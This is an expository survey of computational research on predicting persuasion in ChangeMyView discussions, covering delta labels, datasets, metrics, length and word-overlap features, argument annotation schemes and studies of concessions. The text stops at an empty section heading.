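# Predicting Persuasion from Argument Structure in Online Discussions such as ChangeMyView

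## ChangeMyView, its deltas and the parts of an argument

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. Computational linguists use these marks to study persuasion. They train a statistical model on replies that won a delta and replies that did not, then test whether it can distinguish the two in discussions not used in training.

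Much of this research relies on simple measures, such as the length of a reply or the number of words it shares with the original post. A narrower line of work looks at argument structure, meaning the claims and reasons in a text, their order, and how they strengthen or weaken each other. The question is whether structure helps predict who changes their mind, and how much it improves on predictions made from the simple measures alone.

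### How the forum works

Every discussion starts with an original post, in which the original poster (OP) states a view in the title and gives reasons for it underneath. A challenger is a person who replies to change that view. According to *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), when a challenger succeeds, the OP replies with a delta and explains why and how the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. OPs who give any deltas give 1.5 on average. Other readers may also award deltas, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019), but Tan and colleagues count only those from the OP.

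The forum has five rules for posts and five for comments. Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, list the main ones. Original posters must hold the view themselves, show that they are open to changing it, explain their reasons in at least 500 characters, and be willing to talk within three hours of posting. A direct reply to the post must challenge some aspect of the view or ask a clarifying question, and nobody may be rude or hostile. Volunteer moderators enforce the rules by deleting comments. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, report that moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Users can appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban.

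These rules affect what a model can learn. Every direct reply has to challenge the post, so only the way a challenger disagrees can distinguish replies that earn a delta from those that don't. Moderators tend to remove hostile replies, and researchers usually discard what remains of them, as *I understand your perspective* (2026) does with missing and deleted text. This makes the archive poorly suited to testing whether insults persuade anyone.

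Users can reply to the post or to other replies, so a discussion forms a tree. A challenger's first reply to the post is the root reply. The full path is everything that challenger writes in the same line of discussion, including later answers to the OP's objections. Some experiments give a model only the root reply and others give it the full path. The choice matters because a delta often comes after some back-and-forth.

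### Claims, premises, support and attack

A claim is a statement that the writer wants others to accept, and a premise is a statement offered as a reason for a claim. Two statements are related by support if one strengthens the other, or by attack if one weakens the other. The same sentence can be a premise for one claim and also a claim with premises of its own.

*Persuasive Influence Detection* (Hidey and McKeown, 2018) includes a shortened thread that illustrates these parts. The OP holds that nations are just lines on a map, neither real nor useful. The challenger replies that what the OP has noticed is called a "social fact", links to an encyclopedia article on the term, and argues that people could hardly live together without social facts. The table gives one possible annotation by hand, with P for statements in the post and R for statements in the reply.

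| Label | Statement, in paraphrase | Part | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Nations are not real | Claim | |
| P2 | Nations are not useful | Claim | |
| P3 | Nobody can settle where a nation begins or ends | Premise | Supports P1 |
| P4 | People disagree about which American states make up "the South" | Premise | Supports P3 |
| P5 | Turks and Greeks both claim Cyprus | Premise | Supports P3 |
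| R1 | Nations are useful (implied, never stated) | Claim | Attacks P2 |
| R2 | Nations are social facts | Premise | Supports R1, together with R3 |
| R3 | Social facts make life in a human society possible | Premise | Supports R1, together with R2 |
| R4 | Social facts give structure to a world that would otherwise have none | Premise | Supports R3 |
| R5 | The OP may be right that such things are not real in a technical sense | Concession | Supports P1 |
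| R6 | Some orientation, even a technically wrong one, is better than none (put as a question) | Premise | Supports R1 |

The challenger doesn't address the OP's evidence about borders, but grants or nearly grants P1 and argues only against P2. The OP awarded a delta, praising the definition and admitting to having no answer to some of the later points. Neither a word count nor a list of the words shared by the post and reply would reveal this pattern.

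The annotation also involves several judgement calls. R1 does not appear in the text, so a stricter annotator would leave it out and draw the attack directly from R3. Hidey and McKeown read R5 as a matter of politeness, in which case it may not need an arrow. Annotation schemes differ on such points, and so do programs for argument mining, the automatic extraction of argument structure from text.

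### Three prediction tasks

In the pairwise task, a model receives two replies to the same post and predicts which one won the delta. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the OP wants drivers to be free to choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. The losing reply asks who would define "reckless", and how insurers and courts would assign blame after a crash. The winning reply, which is also longer, describes what happens when cars at 35 and 65 miles per hour share a road, and argues that limits let drivers know what to expect from each other.

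To build such pairs, they match each winning line of argument with the losing one in the same discussion whose root reply has the most similar vocabulary. They measure this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, leaving out very common words such as "the". If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other has 50, and 18 appear in both, the similarity is 18/72, or 0.25. The matching keeps the topic roughly constant so that differences in presentation stand out, but it doesn't control for length. They also drop root replies of fewer than 50 words and require at least ten challengers in the discussion. This leaves 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

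In influence prediction, a model is given a post and one challenger's reply, with no second reply for comparison, and must predict whether that reply won a delta. Hidey and McKeown set up this task with 19,516 training examples and a test set of 629 successes and 1,836 failures. "Failure" here means only that the reply won no delta, which can be weak evidence that it was unpersuasive. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of ChangeMyView posts on social and political topics. Of 3,690,687 comments, 38,165 won a delta from the OP, and the OP answered another 504,550 without awarding one. The other 85% or so got neither. Many of those were addressed to somebody else in the thread, and the OP may never have read them. Tan and colleagues try to reduce this problem in their pairs by requiring at least three unsuccessful lines of argument before the OP's last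 appearance in the discussion.

In malleability prediction, a model uses only the original post to predict whether its author will change their mind. For this task, Tan and colleagues keep posts that drew at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the OP, so that a view is not classed as resistant merely because nobody tried to change it. This leaves 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 for testing. Even in fairly active discussions, persuasion fails about 70% of the time.

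### How to score a prediction

Suppose 25 of 100 replies won a delta, and a model predicts success for 30 of the 100. If 15 of those 30 won a delta, the model has correctly classified 15 of the 25 successful replies and 60 of the 75 unsuccessful ones.

- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is (15 + 60)/100 = 75%.
- Precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, is 15/30 = 0.50.
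- Recall, the share of real successes that the model finds, is 15/25 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.

Accuracy looks best of these numbers but is the least informative, because a model that always predicted failure would also score 75%, with a recall of zero. The example is close to real conditions, since the same strategy would be right 74% of the time on Hidey and McKeown's test set. Accuracy is a fair measure in the pairwise task, where every pair has exactly one winner.

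Many models give each reply a score instead of a yes or no, and AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well those scores rank the replies. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two successful replies score 0.8 and 0.4, and three unsuccessful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a successful reply with an unsuccessful one, and the successful reply scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

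Precision depends heavily on how rare success is, while AUC does not. The model from the first example correctly flags 60% of winners and wrongly flags 20% of losers. On 10,000 comments of which 100 won a delta, roughly the proportion on the real forum, it would flag 60 winners and 1,980 losers. Its precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.03, although it would be no worse at telling winners from losers. A good score on a balanced dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model could pick out the persuasive comments among ordinary forum comments.

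### The main datasets

Much of the field uses a single collection of ChangeMyView discussions gathered by Tan and colleagues. It covers discussions that began between January 2013, when the forum opened, and August 2015. Tan and colleagues used those from before 8 May 2015 for training and held out the rest for testing. *I understand your perspective* points out that the collection's age has become an advantage, because nobody was using large language models to write Reddit comments before 2016.

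Several later studies use a subset of 3,051 posts from that collection. Dambanemuya and colleagues count 283,751 comments in it, while Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, count 293,297. *Persuasion Index* (2026) uses 8,526 labelled replies from what appears to be the same release, exactly two for each of the 4,263 pairs that Tan and colleagues built. The subset is not representative of the forum, because OPs changed their minds in 57% of its discussions, nearly twice the rate among active discussions in the full collection.

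Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, extended the record of ChangeMyView discussions to September 2017. Their collection, Webis-CMV-20, also includes the debaters' posts elsewhere on Reddit, which the researchers use to estimate interests, beliefs and personality traits. They date the forum's founding to 2005, but it was founded in 2013. They pair each winning comment with a losing one of similar length, whereas Tan and colleagues matched comments on vocabulary. A model that relies on word count will therefore do much worse on the newer pairs, and accuracies from the two collections are not directly comparable.

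Researchers still use Webis-CMV-20, though often only a small part of it. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) narrows it to 1,822 well-structured threads, 327 of them with a delta, and samples 250 threads with a delta and 250 without. A thread without a delta has no natural end point, so the study cuts long ones off at the comment that contains the 500th sentence. Martínez Peguero and Watanabe (2024), in *Change My Frame*, start from a larger crawl that runs to the end of 2022 and keep 32,306 cases in which the OP gave a delta to a direct reply.

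| Collection | Runs to | Discussions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, training part | May 2015 | 18,363 | 1,114,533 posts and replies |
| Tan and colleagues, held-out part | August 2015 | 2,263 | 145,733 posts and replies |
| Slice in Dambanemuya and colleagues | May 2015 | 3,051 | 283,751 comments |
| Webis-CMV-20, from Al-Khatib and colleagues | September 2017 | 65,169 | 3,449,917 posts and replies |
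| Crawl in Martínez Peguero and Watanabe | End of 2022 | 255,287 | 11,461,626 comments |

### The delta as a label

ChangeMyView is useful to researchers because it comes close to a natural experiment. Many people try to change the same person's mind on the same question, against the same stated reasons, and that person decides which arguments succeeded. On most websites, two arguments that differ in success also differ in audience and topic. Each delta is also attached to a particular comment, so researchers know which comment the OP credited with the change. And because OPs have agreed to be open to other views, there are enough successes to study. Tan and colleagues considered other debate sites, including CreateDebate and Debate.org, and found none that combined these advantages.

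A delta is still a coarse label. It is either awarded or not, whereas Freeborn and colleagues distinguish OPs who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who merely concede a good point. They add that deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts. The OP of the nations thread may well still have thought that nations are not real. A single person awards the delta, by a private standard, and gives it to one comment even when earlier ones helped change their view. (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) deals with this last problem by keeping only posts where a root reply won a delta directly.) Most importantly, every OP who awards a delta has volunteered to be challenged. Freeborn and colleagues note that the users select themselves for good-faith debate and fluent English, and that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are under-represented. A model trained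 on deltas learns which replies lead willing people to acknowledge a change of view in public, and that may be a poor guide to people who never asked for an argument.

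## Predicting success from wording, length and timing

Research on persuasion in ChangeMyView begins with Tan and colleagues. A program can calculate their predictors by counting words and noting who replied when, without understanding the argument. Finding the claims and premises in a text takes far more work, so a structural model is worth the effort only if it predicts deltas better than these simpler predictors do.

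### Timing and exchange

In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two are about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues found that early arrivals also did better among first-time participants, so the advantage does not seem to come only from experienced persuaders, who might spend more time on the forum and reach new posts sooner. The OP's attention may explain more of it. OPs are expected to be available in the first three hours, and someone who has already conceded a point to one challenger has less left to concede to the next. Arrival order alone is still a weak predictor, identifying the winner in only 54.3% of the training pairs. This is perhaps because the challengers in a pair may have arrived one after the other, while the threefold gap is between the first two challengers and the tenth.

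Some back-and-forth with the OP is associated with a higher chance of success, but only up to a point. Tan and colleagues counted each challenger's replies in exchanges between only the challenger and the OP. At five replies, the success rate was about one in 3,000, and none of the 129 challengers who made six or more replies won a delta. They suggest that a little engagement shows the OP is interested, while a lot of it may be futile insistence. There may also be a selection effect, since an OP who is persuaded early has little reason to keep arguing, so the exchanges that continue tend to be the failing ones.

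Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *What Changed Your Mind*, found a similar pattern in the same collection. They kept only exchanges with at least two turns, and the winning ones tended to be shorter. A model could exploit this without learning anything about arguments, so before training they gave the two exchanges in each pair the same number of turns.

OPs are more likely to change their minds when more people reply, though each extra challenger adds less than the one before. Tan and colleagues tested whether OPs respond to the number of people who disagree with them or to the variety of arguments. They compared branches of a discussion with equal numbers of replies, because everyone within a single branch tends to pursue the same argument. OPs changed their minds more often in branches with one challenger than in those with several. The number of challengers alone therefore doesn't seem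 to persuade OPs, although a root reply that draws in other challengers may have been weaker to begin with.

Practice doesn't seem to help much either. Frequent challengers have a higher success rate, but when Tan and colleagues divided these challengers' attempts into four successive periods, they found no improvement. The challengers were either good from the start or improved and moved on to harder posts.

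### Matched pairs and the advantage of length

Challengers have full control over their wording but little over when a post appears or who else replies. To study wording, Tan and colleagues use the pairwise task, which compares a winner and a loser with similar vocabularies. They exclude root replies of under 50 words because these are often clarifying questions rather than arguments. They also delete notes that users added when editing, and replace links and quotations with standard markers. They train a model to pick the winner, once from the root replies alone and once from the full paths. They then repeat the test on the root replies with the longer one cut to the word count of the shorter.

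Truncation makes up for not matching replies on length. Tan and colleagues wanted to match on both topic and length but did not have enough data. In a pilot, annotators found pairs with similar vocabulary easier to compare than pairs of similar length, probably because replies that share words tend to make similar claims.

Winning replies tend to be longer. A model that uses only word count picks the winning root reply about 60% of the time and the winning full path about 66%. The second figure is harder to interpret because the length of a full path also depends on how many times the challenger replied, and so partly on whether the OP kept talking.

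Length is also an advantage beyond the matched pairs. In *ARGUS* (2026), an analysis of 963,253 comments from the same collection, each additional standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of a delta by between 1.4 and 1.5. The estimate controls for differences between individual challengers and OPs, and for how much a comment tells a story. At a typical success rate of 1%, a comment one standard deviation longer would have roughly a 1.5% chance of earning a delta.

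Longer replies can state reasons more explicitly and include more information, and people who know a subject well may write more about it. The link between length and success therefore does not mean that padding a reply would make it more persuasive. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims for any of their predictors.

Truncation removes the advantage of length completely, but it can also remove part of the argument. In the speed-limit example, the losing reply has roughly 110 words and the winning one roughly 190. Cutting the winner to 110 words would keep its point that cars at very different speeds cannot share a lane, but remove most of its explanation of how crashes happen when drivers don't know what speed to expect. A predictor may therefore fail on truncated replies because it depended on the missing text. If it still works, that is good evidence that it detects something beyond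 length.

### Words shared with the original post

The study's most successful predictors are the interplay features, which measure how many words a reply shares with the original post. Let O be the set of distinct words in the post and A the set of distinct words in the reply. The two sets share |A ∩ O| words and contain |A ∪ O| distinct words combined. The table shows the four measures for a post of 40 distinct words, first with a reply of 60 distinct words that shares 12 of them with the post, then with a reply of 120 that shares 18.

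| Measure | Formula | Reply of 60 words, 12 shared | Reply of 120 words, 18 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | \|A ∩ O\| | 12 | 18 |
| Reply fraction | \|A ∩ O\| / \|A\| | 12/60 = 0.20 | 18/120 = 0.15 |
| OP fraction | \|A ∩ O\| / \|O\| | 12/40 = 0.30 | 18/40 = 0.45 |
| Jaccard similarity | \|A ∩ O\| / \|A ∪ O\| | 12/88 ≈ 0.14 | 18/142 ≈ 0.13 |

The longer reply looks closer to the post in common words and OP fraction, but further from it in reply fraction and Jaccard similarity. The first two measures cannot fall as a reply grows, so they partly measure length. The other two also account for the reply's size, so they better indicate whether a challenger is echoing the OP.

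Tan and colleagues get twelve features by calculating each of four measures for all words, for function words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and for content words, which carry most of the meaning. They report that winning replies differ from the post in their content words and resemble it in their function words.

The finding about content words is the stronger of the two. Winning replies have a lower reply fraction and a lower Jaccard similarity in content words, and both differences remain after truncation. A plausible reason is that new content words bring new information or a new perspective. In the speed-limit example, the losing reply repeats the OP's word "reckless", while the winning reply never uses it and introduces "highway", "react" and "expectation". Each comparison is between two replies that already resemble each other, so the finding doesn't suggest that a reply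 on an unrelated subject would do well.

The resemblance in function words is doubtful. Tan and colleagues found that winners have a higher Jaccard similarity to the post in function words but a lower reply fraction, and the difference in Jaccard similarity reverses after truncation. English has a limited number of function words, so a long reply will use more of them and match more of those in the post. Length could therefore produce the resemblance even if the challenger made no effort to adopt the OP's style.

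Tan and colleagues also divided each reply into quarters and compared each quarter with the post. Both winning and losing replies start close to the OP's wording and then move away from it, presumably because many challengers begin by restating the view they are about to contest. Overall, winning replies share a smaller fraction of their content words with the post.

### How much the features predict

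Tan and colleagues turned these measures into predictions with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. They tuned the models on the training pairs and ran them only once on the 807 held-out pairs, which reduces the risk of choosing a model that does well on those pairs by chance.

On root replies, the interplay features predict the winner 65.1% of the time, compared with about 60% for length, a difference of about 40 pairs out of 807. A "bag of words" model, which uses how often each word occurs but ignores word order, does about as well as length. On full paths, interplay is again about five points more accurate than length. The difference is greatest on truncated replies, where length necessarily falls to 50% and interplay is about 14 points higher.

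Tan and colleagues also tested many features of the reply alone, and most of them look impressive until one allows for length. Winning replies have more hedges ("it could be the case"), more examples, more personal pronouns and more bold text, but a longer reply has more of nearly everything. The results that survive truncation are fewer:

- Winners include more links, both in total and per word.
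- They use "the" more often as a share of all words, which may indicate that they are more specific.
- They use calmer words, according to a dictionary that rates words by emotional intensity.

Adding these style features to the interplay features brought little improvement. To measure meaning, Tan and colleagues represented words as points in a space where words with related meanings lie close together, then measured the distance between reply and post. These distances predicted success when used alone, but did not improve predictions when added to the existing features. Topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, did not improve them either.

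An accuracy of 65% is modest, yet it has been hard to improve on. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 807 pairs. When the models read the original post and scored each reply from 1 to 10, they picked the winner 59% to 62% of the time. The best system fed a model's scores for six persuasion strategies into a small trained network and reached 64.5%. The paper doesn't report how accurate word count alone would have been in this setting, so it is unclear how much of that result reflects anything besides length. With only 807 pairs, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about three points either way, so small differences between systems could be due to chance.

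### Recognising a view that can change

Predicting from an original post whether its author will change their mind is much harder. Tan and colleagues asked people to read two original posts and say which author had changed their mind, and the answers were no better than chance. The researchers' best models reached an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

OPs who write "I" are more likely to change their minds than those who write "we". Malleable posts use calmer words, more paragraphs and more words that express control, such as "completion". Resistant posts use more decisive words, such as "anyone", "certain" and "nothing", while "help" and "please" are associated with malleability. Tan and colleagues connect the use of "I" with psychological research on self-affirmation, in which people who feel secure about themselves respond better to contrary evidence. They also acknowledge earlier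 work that associates "I" with less openness, so this interpretation is far from settled.

OPs sometimes edit their posts after a discussion to announce that their view has changed, which can inflate a model's score by revealing the answer. Tan and colleagues therefore removed edits and excluded every post containing the word "changed". In a blog post from March 2016, Tan repeated the experiment with a basic bag-of-words model and simpler cleaning, and got an AUC of 0.531. Tan also notes that the test data are more recent than the training data. This guards against overfitting but makes the task harder, because the community changes over time.

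The low scores may be due as much to the limited information available as to the models. An original post contains the OP's reasons but not the arguments that challengers will make, and an OP who keeps their view after one set of replies might have changed it after a different set.

### Why sequences of connectives failed

Tan and colleagues also made an early attempt to capture argument structure. They recorded connectives, words such as "but", "because" and "then" that link statements, and the quarter of the reply in which each appeared. For example, the sequence "first" in the opening quarter, "but" in the second and "because" in the third might correspond to an argument that makes a point, raises a contrast and then gives a reason. These sequences did not perform well in the prediction tasks.

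They offer two possible explanations. The sequences may have low recall, meaning that they pick out too few of the successful replies to be of much use, or the replies may lack argumentative structure. Later research could use a better method of finding claims and premises to detect structure that connectives miss, but more careful annotation won't help if the structure isn't there.

The speed-limit replies show how much a program that tracks connectives can miss. The "but" in the winning reply's first sentence only introduces the most pressing of several objections. Its one "because" does introduce a reason. Its point about cars at 35 and 65 miles per hour also supports the case against free choice of speed, but no connective marks it as a reason. In the losing reply, the only "but" is spoken by an imaginary driver arguing about who caused a crash. The program would miss an important premise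 in the first reply and record a contrast in the second that the challenger never drew.

Zeng and colleagues later found some evidence that connectives matter. Their model learned groups of words that tend to serve similar functions, and a group they labelled as conjunctions was more common on the winning side, though uncommon overall. They suggest that conjunctions may make a reply's logic clearer. However, they equalised the number of turns in each pair but not the number of words, so longer replies may explain part of the difference.

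The pairing method creates a further difficulty for structural models. Tan and colleagues match replies on vocabulary to reduce the influence of what challengers argue and study how they express it, and they leave the analysis of reasoning strategies to future work. Yet success may depend on which of the OP's claims a challenger attacks, as it seems to have done in the thread about nations. Replies that attack different claims will often use different words, so the matching makes them less likely to be paired. A structural model could therefore do poorly on these pairs and still capture differences that matter in ordinary discussions on the forum.

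## Labelling claims, premises and their types

Connectives reveal little of an argument's structure, so researchers have also asked people to mark the parts of each argument by hand. This is slow, and the resulting collections contain a few hundred comments, compared with more than a million in the full archive. But researchers can use these collections to compare the kinds of claims and reasons in winning and losing replies, and to train programs that can label the remaining comments.

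### Two labelling schemes

Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, labelled 78 discussions in which only the OP and one challenger took part, half of which ended with a delta. Eight students with a background in linguistics or language processing first marked each proposition as a claim, a premise or neither. They left each discussion's title unmarked because it states the OP's main claim. They classified rhetorical questions by what they implied, so asking readers whether they love Google knowing their favourite shoe brand can be a premise for a claim about privacy.

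Crowd workers then assigned each claim one type and each premise up to three. The premise types correspond to Aristotle's modes of persuasion: logos (an appeal to reason), pathos (an appeal to emotion) and ethos (an appeal to credibility). The table shows how many of the 2,148 sentences contain each type.

| Type | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: interpretation | Explains or predicts something ("He probably went home") | 8.7% |
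| Claim: rational evaluation | Judges something on the basis of reasoning or evidence | 15.8% |
| Claim: emotional evaluation | Judges something on the basis of feelings or subjective beliefs | 7.3% |
| Claim: agreement | Shares another speaker's belief, at least in part | 2.5% |
| Claim: disagreement | Rejects another speaker's belief, at least in part | 2.3% |
| Premise: logos | Gives examples, facts or other evidence | 44% |
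| Premise: pathos | Appeals to feelings or to situations the audience can identify with | 29% |
| Premise: ethos | Relies on someone's experience, expertise or reputation | 3% |

About half of all sentences contain a premise, and many premises combine logos with pathos.

Egawa, Morio and Fujita (2019), in *Annotating and Analyzing Semantic Role of Elementary Units and Relations*, chose a smaller unit and different types. They divide a post into elementary units, which are the shortest stretches of words that make a statement, and leave out linking words such as "therefore". There are five types:

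- A fact is something that objective evidence could verify.
- Testimony describes the writer's own situation or experience, such as "I do not have children".
- A value is a subjective judgement that doesn't recommend any action.
- A policy says what someone should do.
- A rhetorical statement implies a judgement through a question, a figure of speech or a show of emotion.

They also mark which units in a post support or attack each other. Their collection contains the original post, one winning reply and one losing reply from each of 115 discussions. These 345 posts contain 4,612 units and 2,713 relations, and 88% of the relations are support. The 19 annotators were students who spoke English as a second language and could refer to translations.

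The two schemes capture different properties of a statement. In the thread about nations, one point is that Turks and Greeks both claim Cyprus. Hidey and colleagues would label it a logos premise because it offers evidence for another statement. Egawa and colleagues would label it a fact whatever its role in the argument, and use a separate relation to show what it supports. Neither collection records relations between different people's posts, so they can't show which of the OP's claims a challenger attacked.

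### Agreement between annotators

Both groups measured how consistently people applied the labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators disagree on 18% of sentences and would disagree on 50% if they labelled at random. Alpha is then 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 0.64. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

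| Label | Alpha | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, Hidey and colleagues | 0.63 | Three trained students |
| Premises, Hidey and colleagues | 0.65 | Three trained students |
| Premise types, Hidey and colleagues | 0.73 | Majority of crowd workers and an expert |
| Claim types, Hidey and colleagues | 0.46 | Majority of crowd workers and an expert |
| Elementary units, Egawa and colleagues | 0.68 | Three trained students |
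| Relations, Egawa and colleagues | 0.53 | Two trained students |

Hidey and colleagues describe the first two figures as moderate agreement, but those figures come from only two discussions that all three students labelled. The weakest result is for claim types. When most crowd workers called a claim an interpretation, only about 55% of individual votes were for that label, and about a quarter were for rational evaluation. Workers tended to choose an evaluation when a sentence contained a word of praise or blame. For example, they labelled a sentence explaining problems at school as an evaluation, probably because it mentions "bad parenting". Claims of agreement were easier to recognise, since people usually signal them with phrases such as "you are right".

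In the other collection, annotators disagreed mostly about values. They sometimes mistook a value for a fact when it referred to "many people", and some labelled "I am an atheist" as a value when it was testimony.

Random labelling errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. If winning and losing replies appear to contain the same types of claim, the labels may be too noisy to reveal a difference.

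### Recurrent orders

People on ChangeMyView tend to follow a claim with a matching kind of reason. Hidey and colleagues found that 49% of the propositions after a rational evaluation appeal to logos, compared with 37% overall. After an emotional evaluation, 39% appeal to pathos, compared with 24% overall. Premises of the same type also tend to follow one another. Posts often open with a rational evaluation, an interpretation or an agreement, and they rarely end with pathos. These patterns remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests.

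To study which premises go with which claims, Hidey and colleagues assumed that each premise supports the most recent claim. In a manual check of 100 pairs, the assumption was correct 75% of the time.

Some of the errors may occur because people also give evidence before their conclusion. In *Revealing and Predicting Online Persuasion Strategy with Elementary Units*, Morio, Egawa and Fujita (2019) used the same 4,612 units to examine where each type appears in a post. Facts and testimony tend to come near the beginning and policies near the end, while values appear throughout. If the support relations are drawn as a tree, with the main claim as the root and its reasons as branches, values and policies are usually near the root, and facts and testimony near the tips.

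### Differences between winning and losing replies

In the counts from Egawa and colleagues, a difference in post length can easily be mistaken for a difference in argument structure. Each percentage is a share of all units in that kind of post.

| | Original posts | Winning replies | Losing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52 (4.0%) | 127 (6.4%) | 78 (5.9%) |
| Testimony | 134 (10.3%) | 134 (6.8%) | 86 (6.5%) |
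| Values | 914 (70.3%) | 1,338 (67.5%) | 882 (66.3%) |
| Policies | 44 (3.4%) | 55 (2.8%) | 41 (3.1%) |
| Rhetorical statements | 157 (12.1%) | 327 (16.5%) | 243 (18.3%) |
| All units | 1,301 | 1,981 | 1,330 |
| Support relations | 864 | 924 | 595 |
| Attack relations | 128 | 108 | 94 |

Winning replies have 49% more units than losing ones, including 63% more facts, and 55% more support relations. But the mix of types is almost the same, and both kinds of reply have about 0.52 relations per unit. Egawa and colleagues found no significant difference in the frequency of any type, the number of reasons supporting a statement, or the number of steps between the main claim and its furthest reason. The clear differences are that original posts use more testimony than replies and fewer rhetorical statements.

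With 115 replies on each side, the study could easily miss a modest effect. Winning replies average 1.1 facts and losing replies 0.7, so a few fact-heavy replies can change the comparison. Most of the arguments are also less than three levels deep, which leaves little variation in structure to study.

Hidey and colleagues found that rational evaluations make up 9% of propositions in winning threads and 14% in losing ones, while premises that combine pathos and logos make up 23% in winning threads and 17% in losing ones. Winning challengers are also slightly more likely to give consecutive premises of the same type, and more likely to open a post by agreeing with something. Hidey and colleagues suggest that interpretations backed by evidence may sound less subjective than evaluations, and that sticking to one type of premise may make an argument more coherent.

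These figures are shares, so length does not directly inflate them. But the statistical tests treat each proposition as an independent observation, even though the propositions come from only 39 winning and 39 losing threads, and one challenger who often makes rational evaluations can contribute many of them. The overall pattern of transitions between types differs significantly between winners and losers with the crowd workers' labels (p < 0.00001) but not with the expert's (p = 0.59), perhaps because the expert's labels left very few examples of some transitions.

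The number of comparisons is another problem. There are nearly 200 possible transitions between five claim types, seven combinations of premise types, unlabelled text and the edges of a post. Even if there were no real differences, about ten transitions would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Hidey and colleagues describe a correction for their analysis of order but do not say whether they also applied it when comparing winners and losers. The result for opening agreements is the least secure because it only reaches the 5% level.

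The same caution applies to the one difference Morio and colleagues found between winning and losing replies, the position of facts in the first half of a post. They ran two statistical tests on each of five types in three overlapping sections of the post, which gave 30 results. One or two would be significant by chance, and they found two, both for facts in the first half. The two tests use the same data, so the second adds little confirmation.

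Even a reliable difference might not cause success. A challenger may agree more often because the OP has started to change their mind, or because the two held similar views from the start and the OP had less to change.

### Do concessions persuade?

Writers on rhetoric have advised speakers since antiquity to grant an opponent's point before disagreeing. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, tested this advice on the pairs of winning and losing replies from Tan and colleagues. In their definition of an argumentative concession, one speaker makes a point, and a second acknowledges that it is valid before making a potentially contrasting point. An example is "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides." The definition excludes "Although it is December, there is no snow" because that sentence reports a surprising fact without acknowledging another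 speaker's point.

Musi and colleagues looked for concessions around "but", "though", "however" and "while", which make up 85% of the possible markers in the data. An expert labelled 980 examples and found 229 concessions. Crowd workers labelled another 2,440 in two equal samples. They found the task difficult. Their agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.31 on one sample and 0.22 on the other. An expert then relabelled the examples on which the five workers had split three to two.

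| Sample | Concessions in winning comments | Concessions in losing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99 | 130 |
| First crowd sample | 78 | 101 |
| Second crowd sample | 85 | 83 |

Only the first crowd sample shows a significant difference, with fewer concessions in winning comments. However, losing comments also contain more of the four markers (7,503 against 5,536), so the concession counts are not directly comparable. Winning comments have 42% of the markers and 45% of the labelled concessions. If the samples are representative, a marker is about as likely to introduce a concession in a winning comment as in a losing one.

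Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions have lost their persuasive effect on ChangeMyView because the rules already require everyone to be charitable, so readers see "I agree, but" as routine. For comparison, they ran a concession-detection program on Yahoo News comments that contained one of the four markers. It found concessions in 49% of the comments that annotators had labelled persuasive and 33% of the others. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the program had an F1 of just 0.46 on its test set and the Yahoo labels record persuasive language or intent, whether or not anyone changed their mind.

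Freeborn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ChangeMyView. They used a language model to label replies for ten strategies, then related the strategies to deltas. "Conceding and compromising" had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by building empathy (0.39). Challenging the OP's assumptions (−0.37) and logical reasoning (−0.16) had negative coefficients. In a simple logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by about 2.4, but in this model each strategy's effect can also depend on a language model's forecast of success.

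Musi and colleagues count explicit concessions next to four words, while Freeborn and colleagues also count compromises and any attempt to find common ground. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that people checked few of the labels, and that a language model's assumptions about persuasion may affect both its labels and its forecasts. Their regressions also don't control separately for length, and longer replies have more room for a concession. The evidence that concessions help is therefore mixed, and the study with the stricter definition found no benefit.

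### Automatic extraction

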